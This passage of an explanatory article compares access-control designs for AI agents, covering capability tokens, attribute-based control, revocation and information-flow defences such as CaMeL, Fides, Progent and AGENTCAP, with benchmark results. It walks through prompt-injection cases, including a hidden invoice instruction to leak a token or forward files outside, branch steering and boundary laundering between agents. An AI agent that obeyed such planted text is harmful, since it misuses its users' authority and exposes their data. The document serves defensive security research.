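Revocation also has to work along a chain. Suppose Alice grants the main agent access to the folder, and the main agent grants helper 2 access to four files. If the main agent revokes its grant, only helper 2 loses access. If Alice revokes hers, both agents should lose access, because the helper's grant depends on it. This is called cascading revocation. According to DIF, revocation cascades automatically in zCap, since a delegated capability contains its parent and fails if the parent does. The OAuth specification doesn't require that revoking one token in a chain affect the others. In Cedar, revocation cascades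 only if someone has written the policies to check every earlier grant.

The designs also differ in who may revoke access. With zCap, any party in the chain can do so, including the current holder, so software that detects a possible leak can cancel its own token. KYA-OS restricts revocation to parties further up the chain. In Cedar, whoever administers the policy store controls revocation.

### Checking offline

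A service that checks tokens without contacting anyone keeps working during an outage, but it can't learn of a revocation. DIF compares designs by which other systems must be reachable at each stage. Here is a simplified version for some of them:

| | OAuth | zCap and UCAN | KYA-OS | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Get the first grant** | authorization server | nothing | the resource owner or its authorization service | policy store |
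| **Pass part of it on** | authorization server | nothing | nothing | policy store |
| **Use it** | the resource | the resource | the MCP server | a decision point, which may be local |
| **Check that it is genuine** | nothing, for self-contained tokens and saved keys | nothing, if the service has the chain and its keys | a registry of delegations | nothing, once the policies are loaded |
| **Learn of a revocation** | authorization server | the service's own revocation record | a status list from each issuer in the chain | policy store |

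For zCap, the connection needed in the last row usually exists already, because Helper 2 has to reach the file store to read an invoice. If the file store keeps its own list of revoked grants, it can check that list on every read without contacting anyone else. Only the person revoking a grant has to get a message to the file store. For a single server, then, revoking a capability is about as easy as deleting a row from that server's database.

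The trade-off is more serious when many services accept the same grant. UCAN leaves each deployment to decide how to distribute revocations, for example by having servers pass notices to each other. An OAuth service that checks self-contained tokens locally may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

Services also need a rule for when they can't check whether a token has been revoked. KYA-OS treats an unreachable status list as a revocation. Suppose a chain has three issuers and each one's list is available 99.9 per cent of the time. If the outages are independent, the service will refuse about three valid requests in every thousand. Accepting requests during outages would avoid these refusals, but an attacker could then keep using a revoked token by blocking access to the list.

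Subramanian and Sengupta describe two alternatives to short-lived tokens. In one, each token refers to its parent, and the service checks every earlier grant, which takes longer as chains get longer. The other uses a cryptographic accumulator, a short published value that represents the whole set of valid tokens. Each token carries a proof that it belongs to the set, and removing a token changes the published value so that the token's proof fails. An accumulator reduces how much the service must download, but the service still has to fetch the current value, so revocation doesn't work offline.

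Attribute-based control makes revocation easier because one "forbid" rule can end a grant without anyone having to find every rule or token that contributed to it, provided the decision point has the latest policies. But Wei and Xiong point out that revoking read access doesn't recall information that has already been disclosed, and this limit applies to both models. If helper 2 has copied invoice 7 into a message to the main agent, revoking helper 2's capability doesn't remove the invoice from that message.

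### Leaking past a barrier

In 1984, Boebert argued that a pure capability system can't enforce the military rule against writing secrets to a lower level. Consider a Low program with a Low file, and a High program with a High file. The system hands out capabilities according to the rule. The Low program can read and write the Low file, and the High program can read the Low file but not write to it. The attack takes three steps:

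1. The Low program stores its capability to write to the Low file inside the Low file itself.
2. The High program, which may read that file, reads the capability.
3. The High program uses the capability to copy secrets from the High file to the Low file.

The system followed the rule each time it issued a capability, but secrets still leaked. Later papers cited the leaks as proof that capability systems can't confine programs at all.

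Miller and colleagues reply that the attack assumes a program can send a capability anywhere it can send data. Most capability operating systems keep the two apart. The kernel knows which parts of memory hold capabilities, and permission to read data from a file doesn't include permission to read capabilities from it. If no channel between the levels can carry capabilities, the second step fails. They add that researchers have formally verified this result for any capability system that controls the two kinds of transfer separately. (Boebert later described his paper as "no more than an offhand remark", according to Miller and Shapiro.)

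This is a good answer for operating systems, but it doesn't cover most of the tokens that AI agents would use. Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's attack works on any system that can't distinguish capabilities from data. They also accept that confinement and revocation are problems if capabilities behave like keys that anyone can copy and pass on, and give SPKI certificates as an example. Macaroons, Biscuits, zCaps and UCANs are all data in the same sense.

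Miller and Shapiro's solution shows the difference between object capabilities and macaroons. They build a one-way channel from two small objects that share a variable. The lower program gets an object that stores a whole number in the variable, and the higher program gets one that returns that number. An object capability can't go through this channel because it isn't a number, but a macaroon can because it is text, which can be written as a series of numbers.

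Proof of possession doesn't prevent the leak. The High program can't use a certificate issued to the Low program's key, but the Low program can sign a further link to the High program's key and leave that link in the Low file. The High program then has a valid chain. To stop this, the file store would have to make an attribute-based check, comparing the High program's clearance with the file's label when it receives the request.

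Alternatively, a company can control what each agent can communicate with. In an object-capability system, a program can give a capability only to something it can already reach. Miller and Shapiro use this to confine an untrusted calculator. The customer runs the manufacturer's code in an environment where it has only the connections she chooses. She couldn't confine a calculator running on the manufacturer's website, because she can't know what else it is connected to. Similarly, Alice's company can start helper 2 in a sandbox that connects only to the file store and the main agent, but it can't confine an agent that runs on a supplier's servers. Even the sandbox controls only open communication. Miller and Shapiro set aside hidden signals, such as messages encoded in the timing of a program's requests.

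### Listing who has access

Suppose invoice 7 has leaked and a security officer wants to know who could have read it. She could find out from an access-control list, but with capabilities she may not be able to tell, because holders may have passed on copies without telling anyone. Karger and Herbert raised this objection to capabilities in 1984, and it is probably the hardest of the classic objections to answer.

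Miller and Shapiro reply that the list shows less than it seems to, because it covers only permission, which is direct access. It doesn't cover authority, which includes everything a program can bring about through others. If Carol may read invoice 7 and regularly sends copies to Bob, then Bob can read it in practice, although he isn't on the list. Similarly, with a caretaker, the main agent has permission to read the folder, and helper 2 has permission only to use a forwarder. A list of everyone with direct access to the folder therefore omits helper 2, even though the main agent restricted the helper's access exactly as good practice recommends.

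That is a fair criticism of lists, but it doesn't give the security officer an answer. She would still rather have an incomplete list than none. What she can find out depends on the records:

| | Policy store | Signed chains, logged when used |
|---|---|---|
| **Who could read invoice 7 today?** | everyone the policies and attributes allow | unknown, if agents delegate without recording it |
| **Who did read it?** | the requesters in the log | the requesters in the log |
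| **Who gave helper 2 access?** | the administrator, unless the store also records delegations | the main agent, and Alice before it |
| **What proves that?** | the store's own records | each giver's signature |

Chains are better for working out what happened. DIF notes that an auditor can use Cedar's logs to find which policy allowed a request, but the logs contain no signed proof that one party authorised another. A policy store is better for finding out what could happen. AuthZEN even includes a search function that returns everyone who may perform an action on a resource. (An attacker who can use the search gets the same information.)

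Capability systems can fill the gap in the first row by recording grants as agents issue them. KYA-OS defines a registry that stores every delegation and can be searched by issuer, recipient, scope and status. This gives the security officer her list, but a service has to reach the registry to check a chain, which is why DIF gives KYA-OS only a "partial" for local verification. A company could instead keep the chain inside each request and have agents send the registry a copy, but an agent could fail to send it. The list is complete only if services refuse grants that aren't in the registry.

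Without a registry, the officer can't tell who the unknown holders were, but can still work out the most they could have done and the latest they could have done it. Every valid grant for invoice 7 derives from one that the company issued, and no grant can allow more than its parent. If the company's only grant for the folder allowed only reading and expired at 10:15, nobody used a capability derived from it to change a file or to read one at 10:20.

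The officer also needs a record of which key belonged to whom, since an agent may use a new key for each task. DIF recommends keeping this record outside the chain, so that an auditor can identify the parties but their identities aren't revealed to every service that handles the chain.

### Could someone ever get access?

A list of who currently has access doesn't show who might gain it later. Sandhu states this problem as the safety question, which is whether subject *s* can obtain right *r* on object *o*, either now or in some future state. This generalizes the old question about O'Hara and file X.

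The best-known result is from 1976, when Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman modeled access control as an access matrix and a set of commands that change it. They proved that no method can answer the safety question correctly for every possible set of commands. A typical command might be "if *x* owns file *f*, add 'read' to *y*'s cell for *f*", and others create and delete rows and columns. Such commands can imitate any computer program, with the matrix as its memory. A method that always answered the safety question could therefore also determine whether any given program will ever finish, which mathematicians have known since the 1930s is impossible.

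The result means only that some sets of rules are beyond analysis, and that such rules are easy to write by accident. Miller and Shapiro write that people often misread it as a proof that nobody can ever answer the question. Researchers have shown that an answer is always possible for the rules of at least three protection systems. The result doesn't favour lists or capabilities, since the model can represent both. Forbidding commands that create new subjects or objects is one known way to make the question answerable, but it isn't much use for agents that start helpers all the time.

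The take-grant model allows creation and is still easy to analyse. It represents permissions as a graph, with two special rights for passing them on. If the main agent has a "grant" right over helper 2, it can give the helper any of its own rights. If it has a "take" right, it can acquire any right the helper holds. The answer to the safety question then depends on whether certain kinds of path connect the two points in the graph, which a program can check in time proportional to the size of the graph.

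However, the answer assumes that every program will pass on whatever it can. A caretaker therefore counts as a possible leak, because it holds a reference to the folder and could give it to helper 2, even if its code shows that it never does. For agents, it makes sense to assume the worst about the models but to rely on the code of small, simple components like the caretaker. A proof about the rules may also reveal little about whether the software follows them. Shapiro (2004) reported that EROS had a decidable access model and a verified confinement mechanism, but that nobody had verified its implementation or would do so.

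For attribute-based control, Sandhu and his colleagues have found restricted models where the safety question is decidable. One is ABACα, a small model that can reproduce simple forms of owner-controlled access, labels and roles. Its attributes take values from finite lists, such as a company's departments. Deciding the question may still be slow, and these results don't automatically extend to policies that use unlimited counters or free text, such as a purpose written by a model.

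Cedar's analysis tools take the policies as fixed, so they don't address the safety question of who can edit a policy or relabel a file. Even if they prove that no agent can open a file labelled "payroll", someone who can make either change could still give an agent access.

When tokens travel as data, any holder might send them to anyone, so an agent that can communicate with a holder might obtain any token the holder has. The main protections are narrow grants, early expiry and limits on communication.

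### Theft by way of the model

An agent can also give a token away by accident. Suppose helper 2's macaroon is in its context window, the text that its model is working on. The software that runs the agent may log every tool call, including the token. Invoice 9 may contain a hidden instruction to put the model's "authorisation code" in the summary. A macaroon normally works for whoever presents it, so anyone who finds it in the log or the summary can use it to read the four invoices until 10:08.

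People also paste their own OAuth tokens into an agent's prompt, a practice DIF calls increasingly common. The token could be stolen, and the agent's access can't be revoked without also revoking the person's.

DIF rejects bearer tokens without giving figures for how often agents leak tokens, but its argument is sound. If anyone who has a piece of text can use a grant, then every place where an agent's text ends up has to be as secure as the resource itself.

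A private key could leak in the same way, which is why DIF wants a separate signer to hold it. With such a signer, a request from helper 2 would go like this:

1. The model generates the call "read invoice 7".
2. The agent's software passes the call to the signer, which runs as a separate process.
3. The signer finds the matching capability, checks the call against its own rules and signs that exact request.
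4. The signer sends the request to the file store and returns the invoice.

The model's context then contains the call and the invoice, but no secret that works by itself. Subramanian and Sengupta, whose credential wallet is a signer of this kind, list several remaining risks. If the wallet gives the signed proof back to the agent, the proof passes through the model's context, so the wallet should send it directly to the service and tell the agent only whether the request succeeded. An agent might collect a lot of information through many small requests, so these should be rate-limited or require the user's approval. An attacker might get the agent to change the wallet's rules through its settings page, so changes should require confirmation on a second device. An agent could also learn the rules by trying different requests and comparing the refusals, so every refusal should look the same.

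A signer also makes revocation and review easier. If the company stops it from signing for helper 2, the helper's capabilities become useless at once, even if the services that accept them haven't been notified. The signer does the job of Redell's forwarder, and it can log every use. But an attacker who compromised the signer could misuse many agents' keys.

Stolen tokens aren't yet the main problem for many systems. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, of which about 41 per cent offered tools without any authentication, so an attacker wouldn't need to steal a token to use them. In the same study, all 119 of the OAuth servers tested had at least one authentication flaw.

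### Why "do not delegate further" fails

Since passing on capabilities causes so many of these difficulties, a company might want to issue one that says "do not delegate further". The file store could then reject any chain with a link below helper 2. (A zCap service can already limit the length of chains, though the limit applies to every chain it receives.)

This stops helper 2 from signing a grant to an accomplice, but the helper can still request invoice 7 in its own name and forward the contents. The file store receives the same capability, request and valid signature as when the helper reads the invoice for its own work, so no rule that looks only at the request can allow one read and refuse the other. Keeping the key in a signer prevents the helper from lending it out, but the signer also receives identical requests in both cases.

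Access lists and attribute rules don't solve this either, since anyone who may read a file can read it for someone else. A ban also makes the log less useful, which is why DIF objects to it. If helper 2 signs a narrow grant, the log shows the accomplice's key and the file store can enforce the grant's limits, whereas if helper 2 relays the accomplice's requests, the log shows only helper 2.

A ban on delegation may still be useful against software that delegates by default but does not relay. To stop a helper that would relay, the company has to cut the helper's connection to the accomplice, as in the sandbox that connects helper 2 only to the file store and the main agent. Helper 2 could then pass invoice 7 only to the main agent, which has its own access to the folder and, unlike the helper, can send email.

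## Does either model protect an agent misled by what it reads?

In Alice's example, the main agent is the dangerous one because it can both read the invoices and send email. Suppose helper 3 passes on the hidden instruction in invoice 9 to forward the whole folder to an outside address, and the main agent's model follows it.

Nobody has stolen or forged anything. The main agent is the program Alice started, its credentials are valid, and it has a right to read and a right to send. What happens next depends on how someone defined those rights:

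| The misled agent tries to | ABAC rule: invoice checkers may send email | Capability to use the mail service | Capability to send one message to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open the payroll file** | deny, if the file has the right label | deny | deny |
| **Email the folder to an outside address** | allow | allow | deny |
| **Paste all twelve invoices into its message to Bob** | allow | allow | allow |
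| **Tell Bob that a false invoice is correct** | allow | allow | allow |

An ABAC rule that compared the recipient with Bob's address would also block the outside address. Protection in this case depends on how narrow the grant is, and hardly at all on whether it uses ABAC or capabilities.

Even the narrow capability lets the agent choose the words it sends to Bob. A stricter version, "send this summary to Bob", could include a fingerprint of the text, so that the mail service would reject any other message. But the summary doesn't exist until an agent has read invoice 9, so somebody would have to issue the capability afterwards, for text that the attacker may have influenced. If Alice reads the summary before approving it, she will notice if twelve invoices have been pasted into it, but she probably won't notice if one total is false.

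Under a capability model, hidden text can't make an agent use authority the agent never received, so the payroll file is safe. The text can still lead the agent to misuse authority it holds.

### Whose authority the text uses

Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content gets around authorization by using the user's authority. Capabilities fixed the problem in Hardy's compiler because no user could give it a capability for the billing records. The supplier who wrote invoice 9 provides only a sentence, and the agent's model then picks a suitable capability from those Alice gave it. A capability pairs a name with a permission, but this doesn't help much when the agent chooses both.

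Wei and Xiong describe such text as "data attempting to act as authority". Surapani and colleagues say that to detect it, a system needs a record of who passed authority to whom and a record of where the content behind a request came from. Capability chains and most attribute-based policies cover only the first.

Information-flow control supplies the missing record by attaching restrictions to data and keeping them attached as programs copy and combine it. The best-known designs for agents also add a rule about when the agent makes its plan.

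### Planning before reading

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an agent's work between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them under labels such as "$email-summary-1", so the privileged model can refer to a summary without reading it.

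CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), turns this pattern into a working system. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Alice's job, simplified to a single agent, it might be:

```
invoices = read_folder("invoices")
summary  = quarantined_model("Check these and summarise them.", invoices)
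send_email(to="bob@example.com", body=summary)
```

The system then handles the job like this:

1. The privileged model writes the program from Alice's request and the descriptions of the tools, before anything has opened an invoice.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and tags the invoices with their source and permitted readers.
3. The quarantined model reads the invoices, including the hidden text, and returns a summary. The interpreter gives the summary the restrictions of everything that went into it.
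4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It sends the message, refuses, or asks Alice.

The hidden text can't add a line that emails an outside address, because the program is already complete, but it can affect the values the program uses. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) retells an example from the CaMeL paper in which a user asks an agent to send a document to Bob, whose address is in a file of meeting notes. Anyone who can edit the notes can change the address, and the unchanged program will then send the document to the wrong person. CaMeL's tags are meant to catch this. The address came from the notes, so it isn't trusted as a recipient, and the system can ask the user to approve it.

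Attackers can also influence which part of a fixed plan runs. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner has to write branches in advance for whatever might appear, such as a request to accept cookies. In an attack they call branch steering, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can make the program take the branch that clicks it. Policies on data are hard to apply here because a click, unlike "send email", has no fixed meaning.

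### What CaMeL means by a capability

The capabilities in CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning") are, as Willison explains, tags on the program's variables that record things like where a value came from and who may read it. Each tag stays with its piece of data and limits what the program may do with it. This makes the tags different from access tokens, which an agent presents to a service to get something done. The interpreter keeps the tags, so neither language model can change them by writing different text.

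Capability tokens and CaMeL's data tags both attach authority or restrictions directly to an object, and both designs fail if the agent can forge them. But a program with a valid token for the mail service could still fail CaMeL's check because the data it tries to send has the wrong tag.

### Labels and checks in Fides

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called Fides that gives the labels a precise form. One part of a label lists who may read a value, and another records whether the value is trusted or, in a more detailed version, who could have written it. When a program combines values *x* and *y*, the result *xy* gets these labels:

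readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*xy*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

If Alice and Carol may read an invoice, and Alice and Dan may read a purchase order, only Alice may read a note based on both. Anyone who could have written either document could have influenced the note.

Fides checks the labels before each tool call. For a consequential action, a policy can require that both the choice of tool and its arguments come from trusted data. A policy on confidentiality requires that

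recipients ⊆ readers(message)

Fides can also apply different rules to different arguments. For example, it can require a trusted recipient but allow a message body that includes text from the web.

These checks stop the agent from pasting all twelve invoices into its message to Bob, which none of the grants in the earlier table could do. Bob has no access to the invoice folder, so he isn't a permitted reader. The checks also block the one-page summary, because the labels record only which data went into a message, and a summary of the invoices has the same permitted readers as a copy. Alice has to approve the summary's release, or somebody has to write a rule that allows it in advance. Once the policy accepts untrusted text in the body, no label will detect the false total.

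Unlike CaMeL, Fides lets the planning model choose one step at a time. This suits jobs in which later steps depend on what the agent finds. Suppose the planner needs to know whether invoice 7 refers to a purchase order:

1. The planner asks to read the invoice. Fides stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner has an isolated model answer the question "Does this refer to a purchase order?" and restricts the answer to yes or no.
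3. Fides labels the answer as untrusted but also as a yes-or-no value. A policy can accept it, since an attacker can influence only one bit.
4. The planner looks at the answer and decides whether to request the order.

With restricted answers, the attacker can produce a wrong answer but can't fit an instruction into it. The order number would still come from the invoice, so the policy has to determine whether a supplier may influence which order the agent opens. Costa and colleagues didn't test restricted answers because most of their tasks didn't need them.

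### How the tests work

Most of the evidence comes from *AgentDojo*, a set of simulated workplaces for testing agents. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes its four settings: an office suite, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace. Each attack test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and hides the attacker's text where untrusted data would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated system to determine whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were each achieved. *AgentDojo* (2024) began with 97 user tasks and 629 attack tests, and later versions have 949 attack tests.

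Costa and colleagues ran Fides on the benchmark with GPT-4o. They found that 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent with no checks, and none succeeded against Fides with its checks on. *AgentDojo* counted three successes in the latter case, but the researchers discounted them after inspecting them by hand. With Fides's checks off, 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the planner from opening a hidden variable and acting on its contents.

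An ordinary agent with label checks also stopped every attack, but it became much less useful. These are the percentages of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary agent, no checks** | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| **Ordinary agent, label checks** | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| **Fides, label checks** | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

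Hiding untrusted text therefore didn't make the agent any safer in this test. It let the agent do some of the work that the checks had blocked, except in travel, where the policy let many tools run after the agent had read untrusted text. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides's average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

The perfect security score depends partly on perfect labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company has to label its data without knowing which attacks will come.

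### Reruns of CaMeL

Several groups tested CaMeL again in 2026. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59, and four attacks succeeded against it.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured what the policy checks add to planning first. They used the banking tests and also ran Randori, their own agent, whose label tracking they had proved sound in Lean:

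| | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| **CaMeL without policies, GPT-5.2** | 1 of 240 | 67% |
| **CaMeL without policies, MiMo-v2.5** | 4 of 382 | 71% |
| **CaMeL with policies, GPT-5.2** | 0 of 231 | 38% |
| **CaMeL with policies, MiMo-v2.5** | 0 of 357 | 38% |
| **Randori, GPT-5.2** | 2 of 432 | 75% |

Planning first provided most of the protection. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but roughly halved the number of tasks completed. That added protection seems too small to justify the lost tasks, although the policies would probably look more worthwhile on a benchmark with more attacks on data values.

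Some successful attacks exploited tasks that told the agent to follow a document. In one, a user asked the agent to read a file and do exactly what it said. CaMeL's planner wrote a program that looked up each instruction in the file and called the matching tool, which gave whoever wrote the file control of the agent. Both attacks that succeeded against Randori involved a file of payment instructions. Garby and colleagues note that one of the two successful attacks in the original CaMeL paper was of this kind, and that CaMeL's designers consider such attacks outside the threats they defend against. Alice would face the same problem if she asked an agent to pay her invoices, since the bank details come from the suppliers. Labels can mark those details as untrusted but can't show whether they are correct.

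Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged, although an unchanged value can reveal just as much. Randori's proof rules out such errors in its own tracking, but Randori still allows a plan to declare untrusted data acceptable, which is how the two payment attacks succeeded.

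### The cost of planning first

CaMeL also uses far more computation than an ordinary agent. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. CaMeL used an average of 93,700 tokens per task and completed 25 per cent of ordinary tasks, while an agent with no defence used 28,000 tokens and completed 59 per cent. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. With one model, 68 per cent of runs ended without a working program. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to writing, running and repairing programs, and to the extra calls to the quarantined model. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that Fides's extra steps also add time and tokens, but give no figures.

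CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own system, is close to a narrow capability for Bob. Before the agent reads any data, CapLite's planner commits to every action that will change something. Code then allows an action only if the user's request contains each value that determines whom or what the action affects, such as a recipient or an amount. No attack succeeded in 13,935 tests. CapLite used 17,100 tokens per task, fewer than the undefended agent, and completed 28 per cent of ordinary tasks.

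Xu and colleagues then removed parts of the system and ran 7,432 attacks on eight of the models. When the planner could add actions after reading, 53 attacks succeeded. When the planner had to commit to its actions in advance but code no longer checked the values, 106 succeeded. This is good evidence for fixing narrow grants before an agent reads anything. However, CapLite doesn't restrict the text of a message, so a misled agent could still send Bob all twelve invoices.

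These restrictions reduce task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of industrial tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

### When one agent instructs another

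Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that a team of agents can be insecure even if each one runs CaMeL. Suppose Alice's main agent sends a separate mail agent the instruction "Send Bob this summary", followed by a summary that contains a hidden instruction. The main agent's interpreter has tagged the summary as untrusted, but the mail agent treats the whole message as a request from its user. Its planner reads the hidden instruction before writing its program, and may add a line that emails an outside address. The researchers call this boundary laundering, and demonstrated it on a team of three agents that handled job applications.

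One remedy is to send instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, so the main agent has to pass the summary as a variable that the mail agent's planner can't read. The data keeps its tags as it moves between agents.

On a version of *AgentDojo* for teams, an average of 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded across the five models without CaMeL. With CaMeL on each agent separately, 0.2 per cent succeeded, and all of those involved boundary laundering. None succeeded with the new protocol.

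The average hides large differences between models. Attacks succeeded against undefended GPT-4.1 in 36.1 per cent of tests, but never against undefended GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, because testers who adapt their attacks have broken every frontier model they tried. But the result does mean that the benchmark's standard attacks are now too weak to show how much CaMeL helps the best models.

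*AgentDojo* also favors designs that plan first, because few of its tasks require an agent to change its plan or follow useful instructions from someone else. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that includes both kinds of task. On AgentDyn, an agent that ignores every instruction it reads will be safe but won't finish much of the work.

### Do these results favour attributes?

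The source of a piece of data and its list of permitted readers are both attributes of that data. Checking that a message's recipients are among its permitted readers fits the general form of an attribute-based decision, so supporters of ABAC could reasonably count CaMeL and Fides as evidence for their side.

But these systems keep checking information after an agent has read it, which ordinary ABAC doesn't do. A typical decision point looks up a stored file's attributes when an agent opens it, and then has no further role. Fides assigns labels to new text and checks them before the text leaves the system. This is closer to the military labels of the 1970s. Planning first, which stopped most of the attacks in Garby and colleagues' tests, isn't an attribute rule.

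Supporters of capabilities can also claim some credit. The quarantined model is harmless mainly because it has no tools, which is how an object-capability programmer would confine untrusted code. Garby and colleagues discuss another system, TACIT, which uses capabilities in the programming language Scala to stop an agent's code from sending classified data over the network. TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 *AgentDojo* attacks. Garby and colleagues also show that a capability can itself serve as a label that marks a request as trusted.

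The evidence therefore supports adding information-flow control to either model. Its labels work only where one system controls all the agent's data, and an ordinary mail server does not support them. A capability restricted to Bob still works there because the server checks it.

Little is known about how the two families compare on the same job. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test capability models and isolation designs against each other on a shared benchmark. The *AgentDojo* results also don't compare an attribute-based policy with a capability token on the same job.

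## What have tests and deployments shown?

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, November 2026) comes closest to that missing comparison. It tested the AGENTCAP system, which issues capability tokens, against Progent, which checks whether policy rules allow each tool call. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the two systems let through about the same share of 949 *AgentDojo* attacks. The agent completed 76 of the 97 ordinary tasks under AGENTCAP, 66 under Progent and 79 with no defence.

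The apparent advantage of capabilities here depends on how each system decides what to allow. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the user's request and writes a list of permitted tool calls, with limits on their arguments. For Alice's job, the list might allow reading from the invoice folder and sending email to Bob. Ordinary code checks every call against the list and refuses any that the list doesn't allow. As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new list. A solver then compares the two lists, much as Cedar's analysis tools compare policies. If the new list allows nothing extra, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval.

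AGENTCAP uses a policy that people write in advance. Before each call, it checks the agent's stated purpose, the steps the agent has already taken, and whether sensitive arguments came from a trusted source. If everything passes, it signs a token for that call, which a gateway verifies. The banking policy limits each payment token to one use within 30 seconds and blocks payments to recipients who appear only in untrusted text.

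AGENTCAP evaluates attributes to make a decision, then puts that decision in a token. Progent has no tokens but keeps a short list of grants for one task, much as a capability system would. The experiment did not test AGENTCAP's rules without its tokens, so it does not show whether the tokens helped.

The larger difference is probably who wrote the rules. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote theirs from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's own user tasks, so they knew what legitimate work would look like. Progent used a model to generate rules from a single request, without that knowledge, and the rules often limited arguments to predicted values, which blocked legitimate calls. Each condition was run only once. The results are better evidence for careful policy writing than for either attribute-based or capability-based access control.

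In separate scripted tests of behavior specific to capabilities, AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Checking a delegation chain three levels deep took about 0.15 milliseconds, so speed is not a reason to avoid such chains.

### Attacks stopped and work completed

SEAgent, presented in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is the most clearly attribute-based of the recent systems. It gives each tool five attributes, including whether it reads or writes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output may contain unchecked text. It also records which tools and agents have passed information to which others. One rule stops an agent that has received unchecked outside material from using any tool that changes something and is at least moderately sensitive.

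All three systems have results on *AgentDojo*:

| | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, with defence | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Progent, its designers' test** | 39.9% | 1.0% | little change |
| **Progent, rerun by AGENTCAP's designers** | 45.6% | about 5% | 79 completed tasks fell to 66 |
| **AGENTCAP, GPT-4o** | 45.6% | 5.1% | 79 fell to 76 |
| **AGENTCAP, GPT-5.4** | 33.2% | 0% | down 7.2 percentage points |
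| **SEAgent** | 39.1% | 0% | measured on other benchmarks |

Progent did noticeably worse when a competing team reran the tests, perhaps partly because the rerun restored two attack goals that Progent's released code leaves out of the travel tests.

Progent's main guarantee is that an agent's permissions can't grow without approval, but in the test that produced the 1.0 per cent figure, the researchers approved every request to expand them, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore couldn't have stopped anything, and the low figure reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the rules. The first list alone, with no updates, let through 2.5 per cent of attacks. Only 6 per cent of updates needed approval, which suggests that a more careful user wouldn't face many interruptions. Progent also needs extra model calls to write the list and to decide after each step whether to change it.

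On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. In AGENTCAP's tests with GPT-4o, some of the attacks that still worked changed only the agent's written answer, which no check on tool calls can catch. Others used an argument or a data field that the policy's writers had forgotten to protect.

SEAgent's result of zero is harder to judge because Ji and colleagues measured its performance on ordinary tasks in a separate test. If somebody labeled Alice's invoices as unchecked outside material and email as moderately sensitive, which both seem reasonable, the rule described above would block Bob's summary, as Fides's checks did. SEAgent could ask Alice for permission instead, but she would have to answer every time or permanently allow that flow of information.

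On API-Bank, a benchmark of everyday tool use, SEAgent raised no false alarms in tasks with one or two tools. It raised two false alarms in longer tasks, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the false alarms, but it is a strange fix because anyone can edit Wikipedia. In a second version of the test, which used SEAgent's own memory system, the agent got 68 per cent of calls right overall, compared with 73 without SEAgent. The fall was much larger for tasks with two tools, from 74 to 50 per cent.

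On a third benchmark, in which teams of agents planned trips and handled mortgages, SEAgent's agents mostly did as well as unprotected ones and used fewer tokens. But the researchers had turned off policy enforcement because the tools were simulated, so the results don't measure how much work the policies would have blocked. They reflect SEAgent's memory system and the speed of its decision engine, which took 3 to 6 milliseconds.

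### Permissions that end with the subtask

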